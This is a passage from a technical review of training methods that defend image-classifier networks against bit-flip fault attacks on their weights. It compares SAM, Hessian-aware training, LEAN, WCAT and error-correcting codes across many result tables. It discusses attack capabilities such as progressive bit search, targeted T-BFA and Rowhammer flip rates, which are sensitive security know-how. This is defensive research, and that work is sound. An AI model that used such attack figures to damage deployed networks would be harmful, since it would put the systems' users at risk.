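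It is not known how much of the measured reduction came from such rescaling. One way to check would be to multiply each weight's curvature by the square of its flip step and add up the results, since rescaling does not change this sum. In a 2026 re-test with INT8 weights, Rahaman and Bhunia found that the sensitive tail was the same size after Hessian-aware training as after normal training.

In *SAMSON*, Mordido, Henwood and colleagues (2022) discuss the same problem for sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), a common method of finding flat regions of the loss. Their version of SAM changes each weight by an amount that depends on the weight's size and on the largest weights in its layer. They designed it for analog chips, where noise slightly disturbs every weight, and not to stop bit-flip attacks.

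### The conflict over sharpness-aware minimization

SAM looks for weights whose whole neighbourhood has a low loss:

minimize over w: max L(w + ε), with ‖ε‖₂ ≤ ρ.

The vector ε is a change to all the weights, and its length cannot exceed the radius ρ. Finding the exact change that raises the loss most would take too long, so SAM approximates it with one step of length ρ in the direction of the gradient, where the loss rises fastest. It then calculates the gradient at that point and uses it to update the original weights. SAM needs no second derivatives, so it takes much less computation than Hessian-aware training.

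SAR, a method published in the *Journal of Systems Architecture*, uses SAM to defend against bit flips. Pranto and colleagues, however, conclude that SAM and similar methods do not make networks more resilient to bit flips. They compared SAM on BaseNet with AdaHessian, which uses estimates of curvature to adjust the size of each update, and HERO, which trains networks to withstand small, bounded changes to their weights.

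| Training of BaseNet | Clean accuracy | Erratic parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.73% | 48.27% |
| SAM | 97.15% | 48.63% |
| AdaHessian | 98.88% | 47.72% |
| HERO | 98.27% | 47.04% |
| Hessian-aware | 98.66% | 38.83% |

On this measure, SAM was no better than standard training, and the other two methods helped only slightly. However, BaseNet has just 21,840 weights, and SAM may not have been tested fairly. It lowered accuracy by 1.6 points, whereas Mordido and colleagues found that it improved three of five CIFAR-10 networks and lowered the accuracy of the others by at most about 0.1 points. It also failed to flatten the loss on MNIST, where the average trace was 134 with SAM and 124 with standard training. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether SAM protects against bit flips when it does flatten the loss.

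Some evidence on the other side comes from networks with coarser weights. *Memory Faults in Activation-sparse Quantized Deep Neural Networks* (2024) combined sharpness-aware training with quantization and exposed 4-bit networks to random bit flips. At a 3% fault rate, this training raised accuracy by 6.70 percentage points in one comparison and 12.49 in another.

The two results can both be right, because the experiments differ in almost everything that matters:

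| | Pranto and colleagues | *Memory Faults in Activation-sparse Quantized Deep Neural Networks* |
|---|---|---|
| Number format | 32-bit floating point | 4-bit quantized |
| Largest change from one flip | Practically unlimited | Limited by the layer's range |
| Fault model | Every bit in turn, one at a time | Random flips across the network |
| Metric | Share of weights with a damaging bit | Accuracy with faults present |

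A flatter loss can reduce the combined harm of many bounded errors and still not prevent one enormous weight from ruining the network. Neither experiment tested SAM against an attacker who chooses several flips in INT8 weights, which is the most important case for bit-flip attacks on quantized models.

### How far SAM's protection reaches

The radius gives some idea of what to expect in that case, because SAM never trains on weight changes larger than its radius. Mordido and colleagues used SAM's usual radius of 0.05 on CIFAR-10. Spread over the 11 million weights of a ResNet-18, this is a typical change of about 0.000015 per weight. The sign-bit flip in the earlier INT8 example changes a single weight by 0.504, ten times the entire radius, and thirteen such flips move the network a distance of 1.8 from its trained weights.

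A larger radius seems the obvious remedy, but it can stop the network from learning. Jacobson, Feinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Incorruptible Neural Networks*, compared SAM with training on random weight noise, using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They then added random noise to every weight, scaled to the largest weight in each filter. These are the accuracies for the best setting of each method:

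| Noise level in the test | Standard training | SAM | Training on random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 77.24% | 79.12% | 77.65% |
| 0.03 | 71.95% | 76.82% | 76.26% |
| 0.05 | 56.21% | 66.51% | 71.04% |
| 0.07 | 47.09% | 53.61% | 61.36% |

SAM was the best method for small noise but clearly worse than training with random noise for large noise. Raising the radius to 0.8 further reduced accuracy at the highest noise level, to 19.02%. Jacobson and colleagues explain that SAM's step up the steepest slope soon pushes training into very flat regions, where the gradients are so small that the network stops improving before it has learned the task well. They call this a vanishing-gradient effect and observed a milder form of it when training with random noise.

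Increasing the disturbance from zero during training helped both methods. At the highest noise level, SAM's accuracy rose to 60.24%, but training on random noise reached 65.27%. In simulations of two types of analog memory, SAM again did better on the one with small errors, while training on random noise did better on the one whose errors were about ten times as large.

These experiments used continuous noise on every weight, so they do not directly measure resistance to bit flips. They suggest that a defence against large weight changes should use large changes during training, as RandBET does by flipping random bits. Jacobson and colleagues found that training with noise stronger than the expected noise usually gave the best results.

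In *FAT-RABBIT*, Pourmehrani, Bahrami and colleagues (2024) added a modified version of SAM, called M-SAM, to their fault-aware training to improve robustness to large changes in individual bits. They report that the combination withstands bit-flip attacks and needs no extra hardware.

For binary networks, Tran's *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Directly on the Boolean Hypercube* replaces SAM's radius with a limit of k flipped weights. The method searches for the most harmful set of flips within that limit, then updates the network to lower the loss under those flips. The aim is better accuracy on new data, but the objective is nearly the same as that of AdvBET, which also trains against the worst flips within a limit. This version of SAM is therefore a form of adversarial bit error training, and it has the same difficulty finding the worst flips quickly enough to train on them.

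## Lowering the sensitivity of the most damaging weights

Hessian-aware training flattened the loss on average but left as many highly sensitive weights as ordinary training did. LEAN, which Rahaman and Bhunia published in October 2026, targets those weights. It retrains a trained network for ten epochs with a penalty on the two factors of sensitivity, the gradient and the flip step.

In the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 described earlier, the top 1% of weights account for 19.5% of the estimated damage, and the next 8% account for most of the rest. After LEAN, only 0.11% of the weights were as sensitive as the original top 1%, and accuracy fell from 95.1% to 94.9%. Tests with real flips confirmed that the worst weights had become less dangerous. Nearly all of that gain came from narrowing the layers' ranges rather than lowering the gradients.

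LEAN is meant to be combined with an error-correcting code, because it leaves fewer highly sensitive weights, which take less overhead to protect, and because LEAN alone doesn't stop an attacker who can flip any bit.

### Measuring the tail

Before retraining, the computer estimates the sensitivity of every weight and records the cut-offs for the top 1% and the top 9%. After retraining, it estimates the sensitivities again and counts how many weights still exceed the original cut-offs. New cut-offs wouldn't show whether sensitivity had fallen, because 1% of the weights are always in the top 1%.

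Training can lower the range of a layer's weights or the Hessian trace just by rescaling the layer. Rescaling does not lower sensitivity, because the flip step and the gradients change in inverse proportion.

### The two penalties

LEAN minimizes the ordinary loss L plus two penalties:

L + λ · (P_tail + β · P_range)

The range penalty discourages outliers in each layer:

P_range = Σₗ mean(max(0, |Wₗ| − q₉₉(|Wₗ|)))²

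Here q₉₉ is the magnitude that 99% of the weights in layer l do not exceed, so only the largest 1% of each layer's weights contribute to the penalty. In a layer where the largest weight is 0.5 and q₉₉ is 0.1, the penalty pulls the largest weight down towards 0.1, which can shrink the layer's flip step by up to a factor of five. The penalty has the same purpose as weight clipping, but the engineer does not have to choose a limit because q₉₉ is computed from the layer's weights.

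The tail penalty is the average sensitivity of the most sensitive weights in the whole network:

P_tail = (1/k) · Σᵢ∈T |∂L/∂wᵢ| · Δᵢ

T is the set of the k most sensitive weights, where k is 1% of all weights, or about 112,000 in the ResNet-18. Setting k to 0.5% or 2% made little difference, and the share of weights above the old cut-off was still about 0.12%.

The coefficient λ scales both penalties, and β also multiplies the range penalty. Rahaman and Bhunia fix β at 100, so a λ of 40 gives the range penalty a weight of 4,000. They did not test whether a different balance between the two penalties would work better.

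### Differentiating through the gradient

The tail penalty contains gradients, so lowering it requires knowing how those gradients change when the weights change. That information is in the Hessian H. If T, the signs of the gradients and the flip steps stay fixed, the gradient of the penalty is

∇P_tail = H · D · σ.

D multiplies each weight's entry by its flip step. The vector σ has the entry +1/k or −1/k for each weight in T, depending on the sign of its gradient, and 0 for every other weight.

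In the earlier example, two weights have curvatures of 3 and 2 and a mixed second derivative of 1. If only the first weight is in T, and it has a gradient of 0.4 and a flip step of 0.5, its sensitivity is 0.2 and H · D · σ is (1.5, 0.5). If λ times the learning rate is 0.01, the update lowers the first weight by 0.015 and the second by 0.005. The first weight's gradient then falls by 3 × 0.015 + 1 × 0.005 = 0.05, which reduces its sensitivity to 0.175. The update changes the second weight even though it is not in T, because it affects the first weight's gradient.

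A penalty that treated the gradients as constants would take less compute, but it could not lower the gradients. Even the full version guarantees an improvement only for one small step on the tail penalty alone. The ordinary loss may move the weights back, and other weights may enter T.

Each training step goes as follows:

1. The computer calculates the ordinary gradient for a batch of images.
2. On every fourth step, it ranks all the weights by sensitivity and selects a new T. It then differentiates the tail penalty with a second backward pass through the network, and multiplies the result by four to make up for the three steps without one.
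3. It adds the gradient of the range penalty, which needs no second pass.
4. It updates the weights.

The second backward pass treats the flip steps as constants, so the tail penalty acts only on the gradients, while the other term acts on the ranges.

Retraining with LEAN takes about 1.5 times as long as ordinary fine-tuning. On one workstation GPU, it took about nine minutes for the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 and one to three hours for the ImageNet networks. Hessian-aware training, which also differentiates twice, made each training epoch for a ResNet-18 more than nine times as long.

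### Results on nine networks

Rahaman and Bhunia retrained three architectures on three tasks. The table gives the number of weights above the old top-1% cut-off, the share of the estimated damage that falls on the current top 1% of weights, and the clean accuracy, each before and after LEAN. They set λ to 40, except for ResNet-18 (30) and VGG-16 (100) on ImageNet.

| Task and network | Weights above the cut-off | Reduction | Damage share of the top 1% | Clean accuracy |
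|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 112,000 → 13,000 | 9× | 19.5% → 10.8% | 95.1% → 94.9% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 235,000 → 18,000 | 13× | 16.0% → 10.9% | 95.0% → 94.8% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 147,000 → 16,000 | 9× | 28.3% → 17.9% | 92.9% → 92.8% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 112,000 → 11,000 | 10× | 9.1% → 5.1% | 77.2% → 77.1% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 237,000 → 31,000 | 8× | 10.2% → 7.1% | 75.9% → 75.4% |
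| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 148,000 → 13,000 | 11× | 18.3% → 8.6% | 72.3% → 72.3% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 117,000 → 19,000 | 6× | 11.6% → 6.2% | 69.9% → 69.9% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 255,000 → 51,000 | 5× | 14.9% → 9.2% | 80.7% → 80.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 1,383,000 → 199,000 | 7× | 26.0% → 18.3% | 73.4% → 73.3% |

The tail shrank 5 to 13 times, and no network lost more than half a point of accuracy. The reductions were smallest on ImageNet.

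The number of weights above the cut-off fell ninefold or thirteenfold, while the share of damage from the top 1% of weights fell by a factor of only 1.4 to 2.1. If every weight became half as sensitive, many would drop below the old cut-off, but the top 1% would still account for the same share of the damage. That share did fall, so the distribution changed shape, though far less than it would seem from the count alone.

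In the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, the top 1% of weights by gradient alone accounted for 8–9% of the total, both before and after LEAN. Multiplying the gradients by the flip steps raised the top 1% share to 19.5% before LEAN, but only to 10.8% afterwards. More than half of the original concentration therefore arose because many of the steepest gradients were in layers with a wide range, and LEAN removed most of this effect.

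Weights just below the top 1% became less sensitive too. The share of weights between the two cut-offs fell from 8% to an average of 1.84% across three training runs of the same network. Rahaman and Bhunia write that about 92% of the weights were below both cut-offs after LEAN, but the shares they report imply 98%.

Increasing λ shrank the tail steadily until it levelled off near 0.1% of the weights. Accuracy stayed within half a percentage point of the original for λ up to 40. At λ = 100, the accuracy of the ImageNet ResNet-50 fell from 80.7% to 79.7%.

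Most of these results come from one training run each. The three runs of the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 agreed closely, with 0.113% of weights above the cut-off and a standard deviation of 0.003 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the smaller tails, though it could explain some of the small differences in accuracy. For ImageNet, LEAN retrained the networks on 40,000 images from the validation set and tested them on the other 10,000, while the original networks had seen none of the set. The extra data may have hidden a small loss of accuracy.

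### Using LEAN at the end of normal training

Engineers training a network from scratch can add the penalties in the last epochs instead of retraining it afterwards. Rahaman and Bhunia tested this on six combinations of network and task, training each network for 190 epochs and then for ten more with and without the penalties. This comparison is cleaner than the main test, in which only the LEAN network received extra training.

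Between 0.25% and 0.50% of the weights remained above the cut-off with the normal learning rate, which was close to zero by then. Keeping the learning rate at 0.002, the starting rate of the separate fine-tune, reduced this to between 0.04% and 0.14%. The higher rate lowered accuracy by 0.1 to 0.7 points on five of the combinations and by 1.3 points on the sixth, VGG-16 on CIFAR-100.

### Checking with real flips

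To check whether a smaller tail reduces the damage from real flips, Rahaman and Bhunia retrained the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with each penalty separately and with both. On each version, they repeated their single-flip test of the 1,000 top-ranked weights and 1,000 random ones, and averaged the 100 largest loss increases. They also flipped the 1,000 weights that had ranked highest in the original network in each retrained one.

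| Training | Clean accuracy | Weights above the cut-off | Loss increase, worst 100 | Loss increase, original top 1,000 | Average flip step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 95.1% | 1.00% | 0.031 | 0.0069 | 1.00 |
| Tail penalty only, λ = 40 | 94.5% | 0.87% | 0.030 | 0.0061 | 0.99 |
| Tail penalty only, λ = 400 | 94.1% | 0.35% | 0.031 | 0.0062 | 1.07 |
| Range penalty only | 95.1% | 0.13% | 0.012 | 0.0019 | 0.51 |
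| Both penalties | 94.9% | 0.11% | 0.009 | 0.0014 | 0.51 |
| Penalty on all gradients | 94.5% | 0.64% | 0.026 | 0.0058 | 1.02 |

The last column is relative to the original network.

The range penalty halved the average flip step and cut the damage from the worst 100 flips from 0.031 to 0.012, with no loss of accuracy. Adding the tail penalty lowered that damage to 0.009. The range penalty alone provided about 86% of the total reduction.

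Used alone with a λ of 400, the tail penalty made the estimated tail almost three times smaller, but the worst 100 flips did exactly as much damage as in the original network, and accuracy was a point lower. The estimates alone would therefore have wrongly suggested that the network had become much safer.

Retraining alone does not explain LEAN's gain either, because the networks retrained for the same ten epochs with only the tail penalty hardly improved.

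### Gradient masking

Gradient masking makes a network look robust by lowering its gradients without making it less fragile. The term comes from research on adversarial images, where some defences worked only because they made the gradients useless to the attacker. The same can happen with weights, because the gradient gives the slope of the loss at the trained value, and a sign-bit flip moves the weight far from that value.

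The loss approximation from the previous section shows how this can happen. A weight with a gradient of 0.02, a curvature of 0.1 and a flip step of 0.504 has an estimated sensitivity of 0.010. With the curvature term included, a flip raises the loss by about 0.023. If training lowers the gradient to 0.005 but the curvature rises to 0.16, the sensitivity falls to a quarter of its old value. A flip still raises the loss by about 0.023, because the loss is flatter at the trained weight but climbs more steeply further out.

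Halving the flip step works better because it halves the gradient term and quarters the curvature term. In the same example, the loss increase drops from 0.023 to 0.008. This fits the experiment, where halving the average step cut the damage from the worst flips by more than half.

The sensitivity formula also ignores the direction in which a flip changes a weight. A sign-bit flip always lowers a positive weight and raises a negative one. If the loss slopes downward in that direction, the gradient term predicts that the flip will improve the network, but the formula counts it as damage because it uses the gradient's absolute value.

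Gradient masking can leave dangerous weights unprotected when an engineer uses estimated sensitivity to decide which weights an error-correcting code should cover. It can also make a test with progressive bit search overestimate robustness, because the search measures actual damage only for the bits that its gradient ranking selects. An attack that needs no gradients, such as the sign flips of Galil and colleagues, could still find weights that the search overlooks.

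A defence that lowers gradients therefore needs a test with real flips, as Rahaman and Bhunia also recommend. Their own check is good but incomplete evidence, because it covers one network and flips one bit at a time. It could also miss masked weights, since it mostly selects weights using the estimate it is meant to check. If the network had 5,000 dangerous weights with low gradients, a random sample of 1,000 from 11 million would include fewer than one of them on average. Flipping the original top 1,000 again reduces this problem, because those weights were dangerous before retraining and the flips would reveal any that still are, even if their gradients had fallen.

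### Why some sensitive weights remain

However strong the penalty, about 0.1% of the ResNet-18's weights stayed above the old cut-off. The range penalty can bring the largest weight in a layer down to the level of q₉₉, but going further would mean squeezing the ordinary weights as well. The largest possible reduction in the flip step is therefore

ρ = max|W| / q₉₉(|W|).

In the example with a largest weight of 0.5 and a q₉₉ of 0.1, ρ is 5. In the first convolutional layer of the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, ρ is only 1.7, the lowest value in the network. That layer kept 92% of its sensitive weights, while the deep layers lost all of theirs. Four fifths of the 12,600 weights still above the cut-off were in the first convolution and the first group of layers after it.

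The tail penalty could not make up for this. Every input passes through these small early layers, and Rahaman and Bhunia argue that the gradients in these layers cannot fall without changing what the network computes. Across the network, the tail penalty mostly evened out the highest sensitivities, because weights that became less sensitive left T and other weights replaced them. More training would probably not help much, since the penalty stopped falling after six to eight of the ten epochs.

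The first layer was also the weak point of the clipped SimpleNet until training on adversarially chosen flips protected it. Such training might therefore complement LEAN where there are no outliers to remove, but Rahaman and Bhunia did not test the combination.

### Treating the worst weights or all of them

Two years before LEAN, Pourmehrani and colleagues designed FAT-RABBIT with a similar aim. It trains a network so that only a few weights can strongly affect the output, which leaves an attacker fewer useful targets. They presented it at the IEEE International Test Conference in November 2024 as a low-overhead defence for networks on custom chips, and reported that it was robust to bit-flip attacks even without M-SAM. The LEAN experiment suggests that evaluations of such methods should count the influential weights using real bit flips as well as gradients.

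Treating all weights alike is less effective. Rahaman and Bhunia also tested a general penalty on the squared length of the whole gradient (last row of the real-flip table), but it acted mostly on weights that were never dangerous. At the strongest setting that kept accuracy within one percentage point of the original, 0.64% of the weights remained above the cut-off and the worst flips did only slightly less damage. A penalty three times as strong lowered accuracy to 88% without shrinking the tail further.

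But targeting only the most sensitive weights did not work either, since the tail penalty failed without the range penalty. The range penalty also targets a few weights, but it selects them by size. It directly changes at most 1% of the weights in each layer, and this shortens the flip step for every weight in the layer. That is probably why it improved robustness so much with so little loss of accuracy.

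Two earlier defences also reshape the weights of every layer. When Rahaman and Bhunia applied piecewise clustering, from He and colleagues, to the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, it left 0.89% of the weights above the cut-off. WCAT, a method from Chitsaz and colleagues that learns the weight range, left 0.17%, close to LEAN's 0.11%. Rahaman and Bhunia fine-tuned with each of the older methods for only ten epochs, so both might have done better with their original training recipes. Still, as in the ablation, the methods that narrowed the range most directly left the smallest share of weights above the cut-off.

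Making only a few weights less sensitive would achieve little. The original ResNet-18 had 112,000 weights in its sensitive tail, so an attacker who could no longer exploit the best hundred could target the next most sensitive ones. LEAN still leaves about 13,000 weights in the tail, and progressive bit search can break an undefended network of this kind with a few dozen flips or fewer.

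## Five defences under the same attack

Rahaman and Bhunia fine-tuned an 8-bit ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for ten epochs with each of five defences, then ran the same progressive bit search against each one. The defences were LEAN and four earlier methods: piecewise clustering, WCAT, Hessian-aware training, and Forget-and-Rewire, which Nazari and colleagues designed for transformers in 2024.

Training alone let the networks withstand at most a few dozen extra flips, and every network was at or near chance level after 100. The methods differed clearly only when an error-correcting code also protected the most sensitive 1% of the weights.

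### Without an error-correcting code

All the networks started with a clean accuracy of about 95%. These are their accuracies after a given number of flips:

| Training | 10 flips | 25 flips | 50 flips | 100 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 41% | 11% | 10% | 10% |
| Piecewise clustering | 44% | 11% | 10% | 10% |
| Hessian-aware | 44% | 11% | 10% | 10% |
| Forget-and-Rewire | 16% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
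| WCAT | 80% | 48% | 18% | 11% |
| LEAN (λ = 40) | 81% | 36% | 10% | 10% |

Clustering and Hessian-aware training made no measurable difference, although each had roughly doubled the number of flips needed in its original tests. WCAT and LEAN helped. The undefended network dropped to 11% accuracy between 10 and 25 flips, the LEAN network to 10% between 25 and 50, and the WCAT network to 11% between 50 and 100. LEAN therefore multiplied the number of flips needed to reach chance level by less than five, and WCAT by between two and ten.

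The 10-flip column is less informative about the defences than it looks, because two undefended networks can score very differently after 10 flips. Rahaman and Bhunia attacked another normally trained ResNet-18, the control for their experiment with LEAN at the end of training. Its clean accuracy was 95.3%, close to the 95.1% of the undefended network in the table, but after 10 flips it still scored 86%, compared with 41% for the one in the table. That was also higher than the score of every defended network. After 25 flips it too had fallen to 11%.

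The end-of-training experiment also gives better evidence for LEAN than the main comparison does, because its networks share most of their training. Four networks trained with the LEAN penalties in the last 10 or 20 epochs scored between 65% and 91% after 25 flips, while the control scored 11%. A gap that large in all four is unlikely to be due to chance. But after 50 flips the best scored 53% and the other three scored below 30%, and after 100 flips none scored above 13%.

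None of this is surprising, given how many sensitive weights remain even after LEAN.

### With a code over 1% of the weights

The code in this test covers the top four bits of each protected weight. It stores 84 check bits, known as parity, for every 43 bits of data, and can repair up to 12 flipped bits in each block. Rahaman and Bhunia store the parity in the lowest bits of insensitive weights, so it takes no extra memory. The attacker knows which weights the code covers.

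| Training | 100 flips | 200 flips | 300 flips | 500 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 93% | 26% | 17% | 10% |
| Piecewise clustering | 95% | 33% | 22% | 14% |
| Hessian-aware | 95% | 31% | 22% | 14% |
| Forget-and-Rewire | 95% | 95% | 45% | 12% |
| WCAT | 95% | 95% | 94% | 75% |
| LEAN (λ = 40) | 95% | 95% | 95% | 94% |

The code gave the biggest single improvement. It kept the otherwise undefended network at 93% after 100 flips, whereas 25 flips had ruined the same network without it. Training then determined how many more flips the network could withstand.

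In an undefended network, a code over the most sensitive 1% of weights protects only that tail, so the attacker targets the weights just below the cutoff, which are nearly as damaging. After LEAN, only 0.11% of the weights are as sensitive as the original tail. The same code therefore also covers many moderately sensitive weights, and attacking the best remaining targets does much less harm. Clustering, Hessian-aware training and Forget-and-Rewire left between 0.89% and 1.05% of the weights in the tail, which took up all or nearly all of the code's coverage.

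The LEAN row shows one training run. Rahaman and Bhunia trained this network three times, and all three versions still scored 94% or more after 300 flips. After 500 flips, two scored 94% and the third had fallen to chance. The average of the three is about 66%, lower than the 75% from the single WCAT run. These results support the claim that LEAN with a code survives 300 flips, but they don't establish that it is better than WCAT.

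A small tail did not guarantee a good result. The range penalty alone left 0.13% of the weights in the tail, fewer than WCAT did, yet accuracy fell to 77% after 300 flips and 49% after 500. Rahaman and Bhunia point out that the damage from the weights just outside the code also matters.

In the network trained with only the tail penalty (λ = 400), single flips in the worst weights did as much damage as in the original network, but with the code the network held 91% after 300 flips. Gradient masking may explain this. LEAN includes the same penalty at a tenth of the strength, so an attack that doesn't rely on gradients would be a useful check on its result as well.

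The control from the end-of-training experiment was again more robust than the undefended network in the table, with 93% after 200 flips and 78% after 300. The paper's text puts its failure at 200 flips, which does not match these figures. One LEAN version from the same experiment did worse than the control at 300 flips, with 31%.

Rahaman and Bhunia also tested the code on an ImageNet ResNet-18. They report 83% after 100 flips and 72% after 200 for LEAN, compared with 69% and 41% for the normal network. These can't be ordinary accuracies, because the network scores only 69.9% before any attack, but they may be shares of the clean accuracy. Either way, LEAN did better than the normal network, but it gave less protection than on CIFAR-10.

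For all the results with a code, Rahaman and Bhunia assumed that the code corrects every flip in a covered bit, rather than simulating the repairs. This assumption holds only while no block contains more than 12 flips. They rely on scattering each block's bits across memory to make a concentrated attack unattractive, but an attacker with 300 flips could in principle put 13 in each of 23 blocks and defeat the code there. Progressive bit search is greedy, so it would never make 12 flips that the code corrects in order to reach a thirteenth that defeats it. Rahaman and Bhunia acknowledge that a search that plans across blocks could do better.

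### How much parity LEAN saves

A smaller tail can also reduce the overhead of protection. To measure this, Rahaman and Bhunia looked for the smallest code that would let the network keep 95% accuracy when 6% of the bits in the covered weights flipped at random, and lose no accuracy after 25 flips from progressive bit search.

The normal ResNet-18 needed a code covering 20% of its weights, which added parity bits equal to 18.0% of all weight bits. With LEAN at a λ of 10, the code needed to cover only 5.3% of the weights, and parity fell by a factor of 3.7, to 4.8%.

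The size of this saving depends on requiring no accuracy loss at all. Covering only 12.5% of the normal network's weights takes 11.5% parity and loses 0.52 points of accuracy after 25 flips. If a defender can accept that loss, the ratio drops from 3.7 to 2.4, unless LEAN could then also manage with less. Even LEAN's usual setting, a λ of 40, missed the no-loss criterion by 0.16 points at the same 5.3% coverage.

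### Targeted attacks

Rahaman and Bhunia ran T-BFA, which redirects images of one class to another, on all nine of their networks, but only with and without LEAN. They did not test the other four defences this way. Each attack had 30 flips, and the table gives the average success rate over three pairs of classes:

| Task and network | Normal, no code | Normal, 1% code | LEAN, no code | LEAN, 1% code |
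|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 95.4% | 92.7% | 44.6% | 3.9% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 95.8% | 86.1% | 25.3% | 5.3% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 56.2% | 30.2% | 7.3% | 5.4% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 96.0% | 96.7% | 75.3% | 70.7% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 96.7% | 85.3% | 82.7% | 55.3% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 92.7% | 93.3% | 32.0% | 28.7% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 96.0% | 90.7% | 96.0% | 92.0% |
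| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 98.7% | 97.3% | 96.0% | 96.0% |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 41.3% | 73.3% | 21.3% | 1.3% |

On CIFAR-10, LEAN and the code together nearly stopped the attack, and LEAN helped a good deal even without the code. The benefit was smaller on CIFAR-100, and there was none on the two ImageNet ResNets.

The explanation is that LEAN ranks weights by the estimated damage from a flip on a mixture of all classes. In a network with 1,000 classes, the last-layer weights that produce one class's score hardly affect the average over that mixture, so LEAN does not treat them and the code does not cover them. T-BFA targets exactly these weights. Ranking each weight by the most damage it can do to any single class would bring them under the code. However, Rahaman and Bhunia note that this would protect the normal network just as well, so the added protection would come from the ranking rather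 than from LEAN.

On ImageNet with VGG-16, adding the code to the normal network raised the attack's success from 41.3% to 73.3%. Blocking the bits the greedy search would otherwise have chosen may have led it to a more effective sequence of flips, or the difference may be noise, since each figure rests on 25 test images from each of three classes. Most of the ImageNet images in this test were also in LEAN's fine-tuning data, which favours LEAN.

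### How fair the comparison is

The test comes from LEAN's developers, and some of its design choices favour LEAN. The code protects the weights with the highest estimated sensitivity, which LEAN trains the network to reduce. None of the other defences was designed for use with such a code.

The other defences were also trained on LEAN's ten-epoch schedule instead of their original recipes, such as the one Chitsaz and colleagues used for WCAT. Every row except LEAN's comes from one training run and one attack, and the two normal networks show how much results can vary between such runs.

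The comparison omits binarization, random bit error training and adversarial bit error training, which had some of the largest gains in their own papers, so it can't show which training method is best. It does provide fairly good evidence that a modest gain in an earlier paper may not hold in a different setting. It also favours the two methods that narrow the weight range, as the single-flip tests did.

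### Adding training to a detection scheme

Hessian-aware training looks better in its own paper, where Pranto and colleagues combined it with two schemes that detect tampering while the network runs.

NeuroPots plants decoy neurons in places where an attacker is likely to strike, then watches them with checksums or keeps safe copies of their weights. Pranto and colleagues counted the flips needed to lower accuracy by more than 10%, averaging over five runs:

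| Network | Decoys | Flips, standard training | Flips, Hessian-aware | Decoys for about the standard count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 25 | 11 ± 2 | 21 ± 4 | 10 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 50 | 15 ± 3 | 34 ± 3 | 20 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 150 | 17 ± 3 | 31 ± 5 | 30 |

With the same number of decoys, the attacker needed about twice as many flips. The defender could instead remove 60% to 80% of the decoys and keep roughly the original protection. For ResNet-50, this reduced the time to process an input from 0.84 to 0.37 seconds and the scheme's storage from 99 to 34 kilobytes.

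These counts are better evidence than the single figures Pranto and colleagues give for progressive bit search, because they come with a spread and the gain clearly exceeds it. However, Rahaman and Bhunia found no gain on the same architecture and task. Ten epochs of fine-tuning may be too few to flatten the loss surface, or the benefit may depend on the decoys.

RADAR stores a checksum for each group of weights and sets a group to zero when its checksum no longer matches. In a ResNet-20 with standard training, 15 flips reduced accuracy from 90.13% to 18.01%, and RADAR restored it to 81.13%. With Hessian-aware training, accuracy was 27.93% after the same number of flips, and RADAR restored it to 88.23%. On an ImageNet ResNet-18, Hessian-aware training raised accuracy after recovery from 60.18% to 64.88%. Pranto and colleagues describe the flips as random, but 15 random flips would hardly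 affect the accuracy of a model with INT8 weights, so either the weights were in floating point or the flips were not uniformly random.

The extra robustness also allowed coarser checksums. With groups of 64 weights instead of 8, the Hessian-aware ResNet-20 still recovered to 80.93%, and the checksums took 3.2 kilobytes instead of 8.2.

### Why multipliers from different papers don't compare

Ranking the defences by their published gains would mean very little. Those gains are 480-fold for binarization on VGG-11, 4.5-fold for clipping on SimpleNet, and 2.4-fold for Hessian-aware training on ResNet-18.

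One reason is that the multiplier depends on the attacker's goal. Without a code, every network in the main comparison fell below 90% accuracy within 10 flips, so no defence had a measurable benefit by that standard. If the goal is accuracy below 40%, the undefended network withstood 10 flips and WCAT withstood 25, or 2.5 times as many, in the same data. He and colleagues counted flips until accuracy fell below 11%, while Pranto and colleagues used an accuracy of 0.1% on ImageNet in one test and a 10% loss of accuracy in another.

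The measured improvement also depends on the undefended network, because its flip count is the denominator. Training without quantization lowered the ResNet-20 baseline from 28 flips to 11.2, and changing the normalization raised the SimpleNet baseline from 54 to 385.

Differences in number format make the problem worse. In *GPUHammer*, flipping the top exponent bit of one 16-bit floating-point weight lowered accuracy by 56% to 80% in five image classifiers, including ResNet-50. The INT8 version of ResNet-50 takes about 11 flips to break. Changing only the format would therefore look like a roughly tenfold gain in robustness, more than most of the training methods achieve against a capable attack.

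A multiplier is informative when the same attack, with the same goal, is run on networks that differ only in their defence, and when several runs show how much the number of bit flips varies. Rahaman and Bhunia's comparison meets the first condition better than most, but it lacks repeated runs for the rival defences.

### What a physical attacker can flip

Whether requiring 30 flips instead of 13 would stop an attacker depends on how many bits the attacker can flip in memory. Pranto and colleagues estimate that practical attacks such as Rowhammer can usually flip fewer than 10 to 20 bits in secure memory modules. If that were a firm limit, even doubling the number of flips required could be enough to prevent an attack.

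The limit is not firm. Pranto and colleagues cite Blacksmith, a Rowhammer attack on ordinary computer memory, but according to Lin and colleagues that attack caused up to 550,000 flips per gigabyte. On graphics cards, flip counts have risen quickly. The *GPUHammer* attack of 2025 produced only eight flips in the four memory banks tested on an RTX A6000, or about 16 per gigabyte. A year later, Lin and colleagues reached 114,488 per gigabyte on the same model of card with error correction off.

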